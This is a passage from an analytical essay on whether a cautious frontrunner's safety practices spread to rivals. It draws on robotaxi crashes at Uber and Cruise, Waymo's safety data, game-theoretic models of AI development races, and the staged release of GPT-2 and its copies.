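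But Levandowski also had other reasons to leave. He wanted his own company, which Uber bought for $680 million, and he had discussed the plan with Kalanick beforehand, so he might well have left even if Google had moved faster. Uber fired him in May 2017, ten months before the crash. Eric Meyhofer, who had taken over the division a month earlier, came from a robotics center at Carnegie Mellon University. The division may have kept some of Levandowski's habits, but nobody has shown that the decision to use one operator or to suppress braking originated with him.

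The channel is plausible, then, and the evidence for it is one man's career. To test it properly, one would need to follow many employees and see whether those who left a careful company were more tolerant of risk than those who stayed, and whether their new employers became less safe after they arrived. A departing engineer also takes knowledge along, which may shrink the leader's lead. Waymo alleged that Levandowski had taken eight trade secrets. He, at least, is a case where the two effects would be difficult to separate. (Uber and Kalanick denied ever using Google's technology.)

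### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and did not resume for nine months. It then confined its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and notified a supervisor. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own. It changed the software to allow for jaywalkers and to remember an object's path even after reclassifying it. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision.

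The company also created a safety department independent of the development team and put an experienced safety manager in charge. The NTSB judged these changes to be a real shift, but employees told Business Insider that the underlying culture had hardly changed. At a meeting in September 2018, managers were told that they needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". Both accounts may be right, since a company can add safeguards while still under the pressure that made it neglect them.

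Uber's nine-month pause was the most cautious step any of these companies took that year, but its main competitors didn't follow. Waymo and General Motors, which owned the self-driving company Cruise, kept testing on public roads throughout. They had no obvious reason to stop, since the faults the NTSB found were in Uber's software and management.

Other changes spread, at least in Pennsylvania. In July 2018 the state published guidance for testing self-driving cars, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced them. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied. By late 2019 all six had two people in each car, although the guidance asked for a second person only above 25 miles per hour and accepted extra training instead. The companies were more likely responding to the death in Tempe and to the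 state agency than following a careful leader.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its testing rules. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that any other company could still test there exactly as Uber had. The federal self-assessment also remained voluntary. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while California alone had given testing permits to 62.

### Cruise, which believed it was ahead

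General Motors planned to expand its robotaxi company, Cruise, quickly even though it thought it was leading, which suggests that being behind was not the main reason for taking risks. In November 2022 its chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that the company would not "constrain the commercialization because we have the lead right now". CBT News' *Robotaxi startups Waymo and Cruise press on while other AV companies fold* reported that Cruise planned to expand from San Francisco to Phoenix and Austin within weeks and to reach $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

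Barra's claim was debatable, because Waymo was already running driverless taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco and had announced Los Angeles as its next market. The two companies were probably nearly even. In Cabral and Anderson's model, both competitors may take risks when they are that close. But Barra's decision depended on her belief that her company was ahead, and she treated that lead as a reason to expand faster.

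On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which could not avoid hitting her too. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

Cruise made matters worse the next day, October 3, by not mentioning the dragging aloud when it met regulators. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the findings in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators. Cruise tried to show the regulators a full video, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership and an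 "us versus them" mentality, among other things.

Cruise was less forthcoming with the public than with regulators. It had told journalists about the human driver's role, and it did not correct the story once it knew about the dragging. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that at some point this omission became intentional. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith also notes that General Motors, Cruise's parent company, was a client of Quinn Emanuel, whose report barely covers General Motors' part in the affair.

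California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then halted all its driving nationwide, and its chief executive left, along with at least eleven others. Cruise never recovered as a robotaxi company. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to end both programs.

Cruise is evidence against any simple rule that being behind makes a company careless. But it isn't strong evidence that confidence causes accidents, because a slower company could have made the same error in classifying a rare kind of collision, and a human driver started the chain of events. The clearest failure, the lack of candor, had more to do with how Cruise saw its regulators than with its place in the race. Waymo's caution is again hard to connect with what happened at Cruise, since Waymo was expanding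 at the same time.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's approach can serve as an example to others only if it works, and there is now reasonably good evidence that it does. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers work at the IIHS, not at Waymo, though they relied on Waymo for its mileage.

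The main difficulty was that companies had to report far more than human drivers do. Some of the reports to NHTSA described a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers began with 977 incidents involving several companies and removed those that happened off public roads or under manual control, or that weren't really crashes. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars, which covered about 50 million miles in the period, were involved in 64 of these crashes.

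| Crashes per million miles | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four cities | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower. The difference was larger for crashes that caused an injury, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49. This is partly because Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. About half of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car.

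The method's main weakness is its reliance on judgment, although the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the study does not show that Waymo beats a sober, attentive one. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time. It also ends in 2024, and Waymo has expanded quickly since then. The NTSB is now investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Still, earlier studies using other methods reached similar results, so this study's choice of method is unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage.

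The same data contain 41 comparable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023. Waymo had 16 that year. Cruise may have been less safe, or its cars may just have driven more miles or on harder streets. More than three-quarters of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, compared with 39 percent of Waymo's. The researchers could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because they did not have its mileage.

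### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla entered the market well after Waymo. Its cars rely mainly on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Within days, NHTSA was looking into reports that the cars had broken traffic laws.

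Tesla started with a dozen cars and put an observer in each, so it behaved more like a careful follower than Uber had. It later began to remove the observers. In July 2026 its head of AI said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

Even taken at face value, that figure proves little. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about 1.5 crashes in 380,000 miles. If crashes happen at random, that fleet would have none about one time in five, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have none about three times in five. So the claim is compatible with Tesla's cars being as safe as Waymo's, or no safer than human drivers. "Notable" is also Tesla's word, and it may exclude crashes that Teoh and colleagues would have counted.

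Reports from the following months are less flattering but equally hard to interpret. Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. This count means little without the number of miles driven and the severity of each crash. Some crashes may not reflect on the software. In July, Tesla reported one that NHTSA's records class as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

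The deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems are also weak evidence about its robotaxis, because Autopilot and the supervised version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) require a human driver to watch the road. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in federal records, but redactions make it difficult for the public to learn what happened. The deaths do raise the same problem the NTSB described in Tempe: people trust a system that usually works.

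Tesla's preference for cameras goes back to the cars it sells to the public, where expensive sensors would have raised the price. It would have had that motive whether or not Waymo was cautious. Waymo's lead may have influenced when Tesla launched and how soon it removed the observers, but there are no internal messages like Uber's to show what Tesla's managers were thinking. The present evidence doesn't show whether Tesla is gambling or simply believes in a cheaper design.

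### Has Waymo's openness spread?

Publishing safety data is a form of caution that rivals could copy without slowing down. In September 2024, when its driverless cars had covered 22.2 million miles, Waymo opened a public website with its crash data (Hawkins, *Waymo thinks it can overcome robotaxi skepticism with lots of safety data*). Because the website was public, Waymo's competitors would have known about it.

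Other companies have mostly not followed. Nearly two years later, Waymo was the only company whose mileage Teoh and colleagues could use, because the others had published little or none. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's summary of the study, concludes that it is impossible to know how often the other companies' vehicles crash.

Tesla is a partial exception, since it gave a total for its unsupervised miles and publishes regular safety reports on FSD. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic of the company, argues that these reports understate crashes, but uses them to show that city driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles in about a year. That change is useful to know because city streets are harder to drive than highways. However, the reports cover cars with a human driver in charge. For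 the robotaxis, the single total Tesla gave on an earnings call isn't enough to calculate a crash rate by city or by month, which is possible with Waymo's data.

One reason may be that the leader risks less by being open. A company with 50 million miles and a good record can advertise it, while a follower with a few hundred thousand miles could look dangerous through bad luck alone. Even Waymo's figure for Austin, the only one in the table that is worse than the human rate, is based on just two crashes. A follower whose cars really are less safe has even more reason to withhold its figures, as long as customers and regulators don't hold that against it.

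Most of what the public knows about the followers' crashes comes from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA also require mileage by month and location, and stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions.

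## How the size of a lead limits the leader's caution

In a mathematical model, researchers can vary the leader's caution and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with a real leader such as Waymo in the race to build self-driving cars. The results depend on the model's assumptions, especially about what competitors can see and whether they can react. Many models of AI races also start with no leader, so they need some changes before they apply to a cautious frontrunner.

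### A lead as a budget for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, every team suffers a disaster.

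A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Companies can have high enmity without any ill feeling, for instance if the winner takes the whole market.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − D. It has no reason to cut further than necessary, so by overtaking it earns just under s − D. By letting the leader win, it earns (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

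s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader's safety can be at most D/e, where D is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the limit is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know each other's capabilities. The follower builds nothing in this equilibrium, but the leader keeps its safety low because the follower might otherwise cut its own safety and overtake it.

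The leader thus uses up its lead by taking care over safety, so the size of the lead limits how much care it can take. The fallback plan in the dispute over unilateral stopping and the worry about pausing both rest on the same logic. If a pause cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, it also halves the safety that the leader has room for afterwards.

Lower enmity allows the leader to be more cautious with the same lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a proposal for companies to pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Suppose that both teams pledge half the prize and regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2.

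Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can be dangerous. They assign each team's capability at random and compare three cases. The percentages below follow from their formulas when capability varies between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
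| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When a team knows nothing about anyone's capability, cutting safety brings only a small, uncertain improvement in its odds. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut safety. A leader loses nothing by revealing a large lead, but revealing a small one may start a race to the bottom.

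### A leader that commits first

In the original model, both teams choose at the same time, and when capabilities are public the leader always wins. Suppose instead that the leader publicly binds itself to a level of safety and the follower then responds. The derivation below is based on the model but does not appear in the paper.

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and commits to a safety level of 0.8. The follower then chooses a level just under 0.6, which is enough to win. It is less careful than the leader, as people who fear unilateral caution would expect, but much safer than the leader would have been in the original equilibrium, where the winner's safety is 0.2 or 0.4. The follower doesn't need to cut safety as far because the leader has committed not to match any cut.

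A smaller commitment can backfire. The table shows what happens at an enmity of 0.5.

| Safety the leader commits to | Winner | Winner's safety | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Leader | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Follower | just under 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Follower | just under 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | Follower | just under 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | Follower | just under 0.8 | 0.40 |

If the leader commits to a safety level of 0.4, it uses its whole budget and still wins. At 0.5 the follower overtakes it, and the winner is less safe than before. A little more caution from the leader around this point therefore makes the outcome suddenly worse. Past this point, safety is a strategic complement, since each extra 0.1 from the leader brings an extra 0.1 from the follower. However, the commitment improves on the original outcome only above 0.6.

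The commitment to 0.8 also lowers the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.3, or from 0.2 to 0 if enmity is 1. Only a leader that cares about more than these payoffs would make this commitment.

In a close race with moderate enmity, the leader does better by letting a fairly safe rival win than by taking large risks to win itself. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can win only by keeping its safety at or below 0.2, which gives it a payoff of at most 0.2. If it commits to complete safety instead, the follower wins with safety just under 0.9, and the leader's payoff is about 0.45.

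### When the commitment fails

This hopeful result breaks down easily, most obviously if the leader can change its mind. Once the follower has chosen 0.6, the leader could win with just under 0.8. The follower would then cut its safety a little further, and so would the leader. They would stop only when the leader's safety had fallen to D/e, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the follower. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach equilibrium through small cuts like these.

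A second follower can also undo the benefit of the leader's caution. Suppose that two followers are equally capable and that the leader has committed to a safety level of 0.8. Either follower could win with just under 0.6, but the other could then win with slightly less. They keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. If the second follower is 0.1 behind the first, the first can maintain a safety level of 0.1/e without being overtaken, or 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5. That is half of what the original leader could have maintained by staying in the race. A leader that drops out of contention in effect makes the first follower the new leader, whose caution is then limited by its lead over the next company.

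Caution that rivals can't see is worse still. In the original equilibrium with an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the follower chooses 0.2. This gives them equal scores, and the model has to break the tie in the leader's favor, so the leader would lose if it were any safer. Suppose the leader secretly raises its safety to 0.8. The follower, still expecting 0.4, stays at 0.2 and wins. The leader's extra caution has raised the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. The same thing happens if the leader announces 0.8 and the follower doesn't believe it.

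In this model, a careful leader makes its follower safer only if the leader's commitment is large, visible and credible, and the follower has no close rival of its own. Real safety levels are hard to observe, and frontier AI has more than two competitors.

### When safe companies get copied

A company's caution may also spread because it is profitable and others imitate it. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. Pairs of players race over many rounds, and in each round a player develops either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster. In the main example it is 1.5 times as fast, the same advantage it gave people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

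A player is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means that it starts safely and then copies its rival's last move.

Suppose the race takes a safe player 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000, or 100 per round. Two safe players finish together and split the prize, so each gets 50 per round. Two unsafe players split it too, but they finish in 67 rounds, so each gets 75 per round if nothing goes wrong. An unsafe player that races a safe one wins the whole prize, or 150 per round. An unsafe player also risks a disaster that wipes out its own winnings. The table includes that risk but leaves out the much smaller sums that players earn along the way.

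| Average payoff per round | 20% risk of disaster | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe player against safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe player against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe player against safe | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Unsafe player against unsafe | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |

At a 20 percent risk, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, and unsafe development spreads. At 60 percent, everyone would be better off if all players were safe, but unsafe development still spreads because a player that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often averages 45 if it is unsafe and 25 if it is safe. At 90 percent, the unsafe average falls to about 11 while the safe average stays at 25, so safe development spreads.

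If unsafe development is s times as fast, the players are better off with safety when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, and safety spreads when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, and think it is the only part of the short race where regulation is necessary. But they judge welfare by the players' own payoffs. A technology that endangers the public might need regulation at a much lower risk.

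In a short race, an unsafe rival wins the prize even against conditionally safe players, who stop being safe when a rival takes advantage of them. They lose ground in the first round and never make it up.

In a very long race, the prize matters less than the income from each round, and a small early lead is worth little. Safe and conditionally safe players usually do better than unsafe ones if disasters are likely enough or if customers often find out about unsafe development and reject the product. Conditional safety does better than unconditional safety when detection is rare, but worse when it is common. A long race can even make players more cautious than is in their own interest. With a 50 percent chance of detection and the paper's other figures, safety does slightly better on average even without any risk of disaster, yet two unsafe players would each earn 1.5 per round and two safe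 players only 1.

No player in this model starts ahead, so it has no leader in the usual sense, but it can still show whether a rival's safety gives a player reason to be safe. In the short race, the best reply to a safe rival is to be safe only if the risk is above 67 percent, the point at which 50 exceeds 150 × (1 − risk). The best reply to an unsafe rival is always to be unsafe. Safety is therefore a strategic complement, but a safe player's example leads a follower to be safe only when being unsafe would probably ruin the follower. This result depends mainly on the length of the race and how much of the damage falls on the company that causes it.

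A leader might also matter because many others watch it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same players in networks where each competes with, and learns from, only its neighbors. Little changes if everyone has the same number of neighbors, but unsafe development becomes much rarer under almost all conditions if a few players have far more connections than the rest. The researchers suggest that policies aimed at those few could influence the whole population. This supports the idea that caution spreads from prominent companies, although the prominent players in the model are those with the most connections, not the best technology.

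### When the laggard is desperate

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two rival states in which one starts ahead. Each side learns more about a dangerous technology as time passes. At any point, it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version gives a side better odds of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A side that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

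Whether a gap between the two is dangerous depends on enmity and on how good the laggard's current technology is. If both are low enough, everyone waits until the technology is safe. In a tie, for example, each side expects to lose half the time if both wait. If using the weaker version would decide the race one time in four and cause a disaster one time in a hundred, it would reduce a side's expected loss from defeat by 0.25 × e/2, where e is enmity, and add an expected loss of 0.01 from disaster. Neither side would therefore use it unless enmity is above 0.08.

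At intermediate levels of enmity, the laggard waits while it is behind, but both sides use the weaker version of the technology if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the unequal race is more dangerous. The laggard gambles on a technology it barely understands because otherwise it will probably lose. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely.

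A leader that withholds its product gives the laggard time to catch up. This calms a desperate laggard, but a patient one may become dangerous once it draws level. The leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen next. In some cases it holds back only because it expects both sides to be fairly careful once they are level.

Sharing safety research can also increase the danger. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both sides hold back while the gap lasts if using their most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use it. A leader whose published research cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both sides would start using a technology they had been avoiding. Larger improvements do reduce the overall danger.

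A laggard that gambles can induce the leader to take more risk too, in order to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. How the laggard responds to the leader's caution depends on the enmity between them and on the laggard's abilities. Those same factors determine whether the leader should want a larger or smaller gap. The model assumes that both sides would rather lose the race than have a disaster. It also assumes that knowledge grows at the same rate whatever they do, so the leader can hold back its product but can't slow its research.

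A leader could instead offer the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of being first are high, whether such a pact can work also depends on the size of the gap.

### When the leader waits for the follower

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also let the leader slow its research. Their formulas show how great the danger must be for the leader to benefit from pausing until the follower catches up.

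A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate that the two economists call α, and shrink with its rival's, at a rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the top speed of development. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits at the full rate. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so each firm gains 0.5 if both race, and a firm that slows down alone gives up 1.

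The firms compare these gains with the risk of disaster, expressed as a rate, so the intermediate range, where both racing and restraint are equilibria, runs from 0.5 to 1. The example sets the risk at 0.9 and starts the leader slightly ahead. If the leader expects the follower to race forever, it races at once, because this earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 it would earn by letting the follower catch up before racing. If it expects the follower to hold back once they are level, it waits.

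The leader benefits from the follower's haste while it waits. If the follower slowed down too, the gap would last longer, and waiting immediately would be less attractive to the leader. One firm's caution makes caution more attractive to the other only once the firms are level. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait at all, because it would give up too much growth and still be exposed to the danger of what it has already built.

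Here the leader gives up its lead so that both firms can be safe afterwards, whereas in Armstrong's model the leader needs its lead to be safe. The difference comes from assuming that a follower adds no danger by catching up and that both firms can keep adjusting their speed. If the follower's version were dangerous in itself, letting the follower catch up would be a much worse idea.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms start level and advance at the same speed until one stops, so neither leads before then. Stopping is permanent, and only further development adds danger. When the risk is high enough compared with the profits from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, so restraint is a strong complement.

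If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. If each finds out slowly, each prefers to wait for the other to stop first. With long enough delays, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Whether the firms stop also depends on trust, because each may suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may or may not do so. Faster news of a rival's stop can then do harm at first, because a firm that expects such news soon has less reason to risk stopping first.

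Visibility helps in this model because a rival that sees a team stop learns that it can stop too without losing ground. It mostly hurts in Armstrong's model, where knowing how capable a team is lets a rival work out how far to cut its own safety. This reasoning suggests that a leader that wants its caution to spread would do better to let outsiders verify a pause than to publicize exactly how far ahead it is.

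### When several labs share the risk

The remaining two models are about whole industries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the race has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources has opposite effects on the risk below and above that size.

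These results compare different markets rather than a leader with its followers. In a static model like this one, firms play only once, so a follower can't respond to a leader slowing down. The results therefore don't show whether one firm's care makes others more or less careful. They depend mainly on the assumption that safety and speed compete for the same resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public competitor can improve matters in some circumstances, so a careful company need not make a race worse by joining it.

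In Gan's model, when three equally advanced labs race, each with half its computing power in capability research, the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same pace for all three to maximize their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

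The gap is so large because a racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it removes a lot of danger. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative risk by 0.25 percent, which makes up for receiving the reward later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percent. It adds 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, and 7.5 points because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning the market.

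The table shows what happens if one lab slows down and the other two respond as suits them best.

| Share of computing power the careful lab uses for capability research | The other two labs' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the careful lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

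In the last row, the careful lab has almost stopped, and it achieves 27 percent of what the common rule would. By Gan's formulas, its rivals would finish after about 20 months instead of 18, and its own chance of winning the market would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred. A lab in that position is no longer a frontrunner, so it would have to influence its rivals by example while trailing them.

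Care is a weak complement in this table, meaning that rivals tend to respond to one lab's caution with more of their own, but their response depends on the size of the prize. One lab's restraint raises the others' chances of winning. If the prize is very large compared with what a lab is worth without it, the others already expect a lot and gain proportionally less from going faster, so they slow down. If the prize is smaller, they speed up, because a head start changes a lab's odds the most when those odds are close to even. For small changes, the dividing line is a prize three times what each lab is worth without it when there are three labs, and eight times when there are four. Gan's main example is exactly on this line, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown.

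The White House accord doesn't change these incentives, and Gan concludes that it still wouldn't if Congress made it law. If its audits improved safety, the labs might go faster. In his model, when every lab's safety research rises to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. That leaves no computing power for serving customers, whose payments the model ignores, so a real company would probably react less. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel about 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. A voluntary pledge to go slower wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

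Some of these figures depend heavily on the model's most pessimistic input, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also assumes that each lab chooses one pace at the start and keeps it, so no lab can respond to a rival's lead as it develops.

Gan finds two things that would slow the labs to the coordinated pace, a common rule and the immediate publication of all their capability findings. With immediate publication, no lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. In Armstrong's model, erasing the lead has the opposite effect. When the lead, D, is 0, the level of safety that the leader can maintain also falls to 0, because either team can still win by cutting its precautions slightly more than the other. Sharing removes the reason to race only if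 it also keeps any lab from finishing first alone. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs withhold some research, and that foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish.

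## What rivals did when an AI lab held back a model

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held back a finished language model. Holding back a model costs a company sales but not necessarily its lead in capability. Their competitors responded in very different ways.

### GPT-2 and its copies

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI released a version with 117 million but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), some researchers could already reproduce the work. The company hoped to limit how many would do so and give the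 field time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

OpenAI also had Google in mind. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, describes the effect of a January 2019 Google blog post that listed realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a related model. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that he and his colleagues expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to frame the discussion first. He also called the decision partly symbolic, a way to start changing publication habits before models became more dangerous.

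Other developers soon had similar models.

| 2019 | Developer | What it did with its own model |
|---|---|---|
| May | Hugging Face, a start-up | Kept back larger versions until OpenAI released one |
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Kept back the largest version of Grover, which writes fake news, until September, but gave it to researchers who asked |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | Announced the release of a full-sized copy, then decided against it |
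| August | AI21 Labs, a start-up | Released only a version with 345 million parameters |
| August | Nvidia | Published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, but not the model |
| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | Released a full-sized copy |
| September | Salesforce | Released a slightly larger model, CTRL |

By August 20, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had released a full-size model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The Brown students released one two days later. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because a malicious user had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full model.

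Most of those who held back did not share OpenAI's fears and followed its example mainly out of courtesy or concern for reputation. AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but deferred to colleagues who had thought hard about it. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that a larger release would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought that keeping such models from researchers was more dangerous than sharing them, but he didn't want to annoy colleagues who disagreed. An OpenAI employee thought Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity.

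Leahy is the clearest example of a follower changing course, because he had publicly announced what he would otherwise do. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to release his copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, told him more about how people might misuse it, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that labs would one day need to take their time over far more dangerous models, and this was a chance to make that normal. Leahy changed his mind at once. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, but he still withheld it. *Addendum* explains that releasing it would have undermined his message.

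OpenAI's secrecy also encouraged copying. Leahy told Shevlane that the mystery around GPT-2 had made it more exciting to replicate. The Brown students wanted to give others a full-sized model to build on, since OpenAI had not. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 worth of computing, and argued that if two master's students with no experience of language models could do it, an overwhelming number of other people could too. These copies would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in February, but the model would then have been available to everyone six months earlier, so withholding it still delayed its spread.

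Google helped several of the replicators without releasing a copy of its own. The developers of Grover, CTRL and both full-sized copies trained them on its cloud computing service, and Google gave Leahy and the Brown students free use of its chips. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its specialized chips, which for a time were the easiest to use for training such models. Its staff asked the pair to release their model quietly, after Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. A company can evidently make a competitor's caution less effective by selling or giving away what others need to replicate the withheld model.

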